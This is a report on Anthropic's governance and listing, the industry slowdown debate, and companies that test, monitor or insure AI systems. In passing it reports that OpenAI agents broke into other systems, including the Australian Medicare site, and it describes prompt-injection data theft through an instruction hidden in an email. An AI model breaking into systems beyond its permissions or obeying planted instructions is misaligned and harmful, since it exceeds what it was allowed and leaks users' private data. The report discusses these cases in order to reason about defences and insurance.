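Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated mission of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the company has warned investors that it may therefore delay or abandon profitable opportunities. This legal form lets directors choose caution but doesn't require them to in any particular case.

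The holders of two special shares choose the directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds one of the shares and can use it to elect and remove four of the seven directors. The trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, but it can replace most of the board he answers to.

The other share belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so any four can decide. Buyers of ordinary shares can never hold more than 49.9% of the votes in total, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. If Anthropic holds back a profitable model, these shareholders can sell their shares but can't vote the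 management out.

The founders could also get rid of the trust. NPR reports that this would take the approval of all seven and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against trustees who wanted, say, two more months of tests on an advanced model. A single founder could block the trust's removal by siding with the trustees.

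The structure therefore protects Anthropic better from outside investors than from its own staff. After the listing, each founder owned shares worth more than $20 billion, and the 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion. If news of a delay cut the share price by 10%, the employees would lose about $23 billion on paper. The founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, which would weaken their financial motive to avoid delays, but the pledge is voluntary.

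The trust started slowly. TIME had reported that it would appoint three of five directors by November 2024, but Obsolete noted that six months after that date Anthropic's website listed only four directors. The trust has since gained some powers, including the right to demand outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi writes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

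Stavros Gadinis of Berkeley's law school told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders had helped Anthropic delay Mythos. He said they felt they were "leading the pack" at the time. They would find it harder to agree on a delay if Anthropic were behind.

### The listing and the loss of old allies

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. In addition to its record public offering, the company raised $26 billion in a private sale. It was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price and about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion by 28 November. Investors who bought at the offer price had probably lost money by then.

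Anthropic's suppliers may put more pressure on it than its shareholders do. The company has promised to pay roughly $500 billion for chips and data centres under contracts it can't cancel, some lasting ten years. That is more than seven years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. During a long pause, Anthropic would still have to make these payments, while customers who wanted the newest model could switch to a competitor.

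On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control. "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure," he said. This promise goes further than the company's written policy, which requires a delay only when Anthropic is well ahead or its competitors are careful too.

More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters that day, demanding a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human help. One speaker was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". According to So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Amodei suggested in a television interview that Coxon wasn't mainly worried about Anthropic, and Coxon denied this almost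 immediately.

So8res leaves open whether it can be right to build a dangerous technology because you expect to do it more safely than others, but argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision of putting safety and people at the centre.

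This quarrel could hurt Anthropic's business. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. If people who care about safety no longer want to work there, Anthropic will lose its advantage in hiring and keeping researchers, which is one of the clearest commercial benefits of its reputation.

### Slowing down alone or together

On 12 September 2026, days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei published an essay calling on the whole industry to slow down. He wanted independent evaluators inside AI companies, and coordination between companies and between countries. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the call.

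As thezvi reads the prospectus, Anthropic will admit the evaluators whatever its competitors do, but the other measures have to apply to the whole industry. In the prospectus, Anthropic also describes using AI to improve AI as central to its business and predicts that it will lose to its competitors if it doesn't do this. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay appeared, and another model six days later.

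Amodei says the company is already holding back. In an interview covered by the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, he compared AI development to a car that used to go 60 miles an hour and could now go 200. He said Anthropic was choosing to drive at perhaps 90 and using the rest of its new speed to build the model "in the right way". On that scale, METR's finding that progress had doubled would put Anthropic at 120. Amodei's numbers were an illustration, but outsiders would need a measurement like METR's to tell whether the company is holding back.

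On 14 and 15 September, companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $600 billion in value as traders worried that a slowdown in AI development would reduce spending on chips. Prices recovered partly because Amodei and Altman stressed that their companies would not cut investment.

The promise to slow down if competitors do the same also carries a legal risk. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division on 18 September, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. Companies avoid this risk if they pause alone or if a law requires all of them to pause.

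But companies that ask for such a law have been accused of serving their own interests. In August David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, answered Amodei's arguments for regulation by saying that rules often exist because rich industry groups persuade the government to write them, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026). In November he called Amodei's plan for pacing AI "regulatory capture". Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, similarly thought the large AI companies' calls for caution were building "a wall or a moat" against smaller competitors. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's centre for testing AI models, objected that the companies were drawing up their own auditing standards instead of asking for more government oversight.

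Anthropic's published proposals only partly support Sacks's charge. In the RSP, Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary paperwork, which is hard to reconcile with trying to keep competitors out. Rules that bind only the largest developers would burden Anthropic more than a start-up. The leaked bill is better evidence for Sacks, because a federal law that overrode stricter state laws would make Anthropic's business easier.

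## Companies that sell AI safety and insurers that price it

For OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, safety work is part of the cost of selling AI models, or at best a reason for customers to choose their models over competitors'. Some smaller companies sell safety work as their product. They test, monitor or certify models, or study how the models work. Insurers have begun to use such tests to decide which AI systems to cover and at what price.

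### The case for selling safety

Supporters of profit-making safety companies expect sales to spread safety methods further than publications do. Most organisations that use AI will never act on a research paper about its risks, but a bank's security department can spend its budget on a tool that stops outsiders from tricking the bank's chatbot, whatever its managers think about the dangers of advanced AI. Supporters also argue that a company can quickly tell from its sales whether a product is useful, whereas a charity can work for years on something that pleases its donors but nobody uses. Once a product is on sale, a government can also require companies to use it.

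The cybersecurity industry grew as break-ins became more expensive and businesses spent more on preventing them. Companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks became large by selling this protection.

But paying customers mostly want protection for themselves, as Anthropic's business buyers do. A start-up that needs to grow may therefore drift from working on severe risks to fixing everyday faults, through steps that can each seem sensible. The history of cybersecurity supports this objection too, since businesses that pay to keep hackers out are mostly guarding their own data and money. Work on severe risks needs customers with another motive, such as developers that have promised to test for those risks.

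### Four companies and their customers

Irregular, an Israeli company formerly called Pattern Labs, has found such customers. It tests how useful a model would be to attackers and how well it resists attacks, according to SecurityWeek's *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab*. In September 2025 Irregular (2025) announced that it had raised $80 million, was earning millions of dollars a year and worked with OpenAI and Anthropic. Its tests for misuse cover severe risks, mostly of harm to others. AI developers probably pay for these tests because their own safety policies call for them. But only a few companies develop the most advanced models, so a tester that offends one of them with bad results could lose much of its income.

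Goodfire works on interpretability. Anthropic's research in this field had no commercial value at first, but in February 2026 Goodfire raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Its methods might show why a model gave a wrong answer or whether it was hiding its reasoning, so they could help developers with both everyday faults and severe risks.

That summer, while OpenAI was trying to understand why its agents had broken into other systems, Sam Altman and other leaders spoke to Goodfire several times. OpenAI explored buying the company for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. That figure suggests that developers will pay a lot for work on severe risks once those risks have caused them trouble.

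A takeover by OpenAI would end Goodfire's independence. OpenAI could keep the best tools for itself, and other developers might not want a competitor's subsidiary to examine their models. Anthropic is one of Goodfire's investors, so a company it backed would also pass to its main rival. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that the talks also covered a possible partnership. That could leave Goodfire free to work for others.

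Geordie AI, which sells monitoring to companies that use AI agents, raised $30 million in May 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Geordie AI raises $30 million Series A to be ‘air traffic control’*). Its customers are mainly protecting themselves against everyday faults, such as an agent opening files it shouldn't. Outsiders can benefit too. When an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian Medicare site, good monitoring might have caught it much sooner.

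The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) certifies and insures AI agents. One founder, Rune Kvist, was an early employee of Anthropic, and another, Rajiv Dattani, was chief operating officer of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Fortune (2025) reports that AIUC began with $15 million from investors including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. By September 2026 it had raised another $40 million (Neely 2026, *AIUC $40m*). AIUC deals mostly with everyday faults because its customers are companies that sell or use agents and want to reassure their own customers.

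### How insurance can reward precautions

Insurance can make people careless, because someone else pays for their accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. An insurer can counter it by making careful customers better off, and AIUC's scheme shows the steps:

1. **Conditions.** AIUC sets out the precautions it expects in a standard called AIUC-1. It has more than 50 requirements, covering matters such as security, reliability and privacy, according to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.
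2. **Audit.** AIUC tests the agent on thousands of situations based on real failures, and repeats the tests every quarter. The auditing company Schellman (2026) collects independent evidence about the customer's practices. AI helps to run and analyse the tests, but people make the final check, TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1* reports.
3. **Price.** Agents that do better in the audit get better terms, according to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025).
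4. **Claims.** If an insured agent fails, the policy pays for losses it covers.

An invented example shows how the price can reward safety. A company wants $10 million of cover, and the insurer thinks there is a 1% chance each year that it will have to pay the full amount. Its expected claims are therefore $100,000 a year. Insurers usually aim to pay out 40 to 60% of what they collect, writes Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. At 50%, the premium is

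$$\frac{0.01 \times \$10\text{ million}}{0.5} = \$200{,}000.$$

If better safeguards halve the chance of a claim, the premium falls from $200,000 to $100,000. The company gains if the safeguards cost less than the $100,000 it saves. This saving also appears in its accounts, unlike an avoided disaster. The insurer needs the audit because it has no reason to lower the premium if it can't tell that the safeguards work.

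ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, was the first company to use the scheme. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) reports that the agents went through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures before insurers offered a policy. One risk the policy covers is an agent giving a customer incorrect information. Air Canada had to compensate a passenger after its chatbot did this.

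AIUC has a conflict of interest. It wrote the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, so it earns more if more agents pass. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate investments that turned out to be very risky. Selling insurance should make a tester stricter if the tester loses money whenever a certified product fails. But *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that other insurers back the policies AIUC sells. If AIUC's certificates are too generous, those insurers probably bear most of the losses, and AIUC suffers mainly if they stop working with it.

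Leung and colleagues also describe an important precaution against data theft that insurers don't yet seem to price. An agent is easy to exploit if it can see private data, read material from strangers and send messages to the outside world. A stranger can hide an instruction in an email, and the agent may obey it and send the data out. Filters catch about 95% of the known tricks, but removing any one of the three abilities prevents this kind of theft altogether. No product in the survey publicly offered a lower price for doing so.

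### What insurers leave out

Many companies may already have insurance for AI accidents without knowing it. AIUC's report *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may lie in ordinary policies that neither include nor exclude AI, according to Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. AIUC has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells special AI insurance. But if the estimate is roughly right, a company whose ordinary policy would pay for an AI accident has little reason to buy a special one that requires an audit.

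Some insurers are now removing this hidden cover. S&P Global, citing the Financial Times, reports that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American asked regulators to let them limit their liability for AI claims. Since January 2026, American insurers have also been able to use a standard form to exclude injury and damage caused by generative AI from general liability policies.

Leung and colleagues compared 26 insurance products and exclusions with 55 kinds of AI threat. Where insurers had taken a visible position, about 53% of the combinations were covered, 27% were unclear and 20% were excluded. The researchers worked mostly from public materials, including marketing, rather than signed contracts, so the share that insurers would pay for is probably smaller. Exclusions can encourage caution, but they can also leave victims with nothing if the company responsible cannot pay.

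Insurers are wary partly because they have few past losses to learn from. A car insurer can study millions of accidents, but AI losses still lag behind the growing risk, according to the title of Allianz's *AI Risk*. AI also changes so fast that old records soon become unreliable. The average time attackers need to exploit a newly disclosed software flaw fell from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026, according to figures from the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re in Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market*. Gallagher Re also thinks benchmark scores fall short of what insurers need, so the scores can't simply replace the missing records.

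A harder problem is that many customers could suffer losses at the same time. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If their accidents are unrelated, an insurer can expect about ten claims, or $10 million, and will very rarely have more than 20. Now suppose they all use the same AI model, which has a 1% chance each year of failing and causing every company that loss. In 99 years out of 100 the insurer pays nothing, but in the other year it has 1,000 claims and owes $1 billion. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but an insurer that had collected $20 million in premiums would be ruined.

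Most businesses rent their AI from a few developers, so a single failure could realistically cause losses for many of them at once. Leung and colleagues found no publicly offered insurance product that covers such losses. AIUC's report describes a scenario in which a severe AI event causes about $100 billion in direct losses, but does not predict that it will happen.

Anthropic warned investors about the same gap. Its prospectus, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, said that after a catastrophic AI incident no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, might have "sufficient capacity or expertise" to cover the harm. Ordinary policies offer little help because, according to Trout, they almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure.

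*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer billions of dollars of AI cover for smaller accidents by 2030 if they shared data and agreed on standards. For catastrophes, it suggests other arrangements, such as government guarantees or catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens.

### The case for compulsory insurance

In a paper published in December 2025, Trout argues that insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard only if companies would take too little care without it and insurers are able and willing to make them take more.

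Trout works at AIUC, but his conclusion doesn't favour the company's current business. He thinks insurance can do little to reduce everyday product faults, because customers and courts already punish them. He sees much more potential for it to reduce catastrophes that harm outsiders. A company may ignore others' losses, particularly if it could never pay for them. Developers also race for customers and tend to be overconfident, and a developer gets only part of the benefit of its safety research if rivals can copy it.

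When Trout wrote the paper, he thought an unexpected $20 billion bill might bankrupt most AI start-ups, though not Google or Microsoft. Anthropic has since raised far more than that in its stock market listing, so it could probably pay. The race for customers and the overconfidence remain, and Trout considers such problems more important than bankruptcy.

He doesn't expect developers to buy enough catastrophe insurance voluntarily, so he compares two ways to make it compulsory.

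| | Weaker rule | Stronger rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and users of AI | A few leading developers |
| Against what | Many harms, mostly small | Specific catastrophes |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Widely allowed | None for dangers such as infrastructure failure or biological weapons |
| Who may insure | Almost any insurer, including the developer's own subsidiary | Only financially strong insurers that the developer doesn't own alone |

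The weaker rule would change little, because insurers would exclude the worst dangers and the largest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries with no reason to challenge them. The problem with the stronger rule is limited cover. Trout expects few insurers to offer much more than $500 million.

Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer that the developers would own together. If they failed to create one, the government could force insurance companies to share the risk. The American nuclear industry has used both arrangements. Either way there would probably be only one insurer. Trout considers this an advantage because an insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a rival offering a lower price, while a sole insurer keeps the benefit. A mutual could also borrow engineers from the developers.

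The insurer would probably have to rely on its conditions more than its prices. If it charged 10% of the sum insured, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, and halving the risk would save a developer $100 million. Anthropic took in that much in just over half a day in the third quarter of 2026, so the saving would hardly persuade it to delay a model for months. But the insurer could refuse to cover a developer that skipped a test, as some cyber insurers refuse companies that don't use a second login check. If insurance were compulsory, that refusal could stop a launch.

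Critics doubt that insurers could judge such risks well. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, scholars whom Trout cites, point out that cyber insurers have struggled to tell safe companies from unsafe ones. Trout accepts the difficulty but notes that a government agency would face it too. He adds that even a crude premium based on a company's size would discourage the company from expanding too fast.

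The history of insurance gives each side some support. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, yet cyber insurers' claims that year came to only 32.4% of premiums. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19, while business-interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Insurers seem to manage dangers they have anticipated, even when the odds are uncertain, and to do badly with those they haven't. An AI catastrophe could easily be one they haven't anticipated, so Trout would require insurers to search for new threats.

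If courts ask only whether a developer was as careful as the rest of the industry, a sole insurer can save money by keeping everyone's standards low. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it wasn't careless. He also concedes that successful private regulation could discourage governments from building their own expertise. But insurers have sometimes helped bring in public rules, as when they lobbied for compulsory airbags.

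Nobody can insure against human extinction, but Trout expects that precautions against smaller catastrophes would also reduce the risk of extinction where the causes are related. His minimum cover is low even for smaller catastrophes. If an accident cost outsiders $200 billion, as in the earlier example, a $2 billion policy would pay for 1% of their losses.
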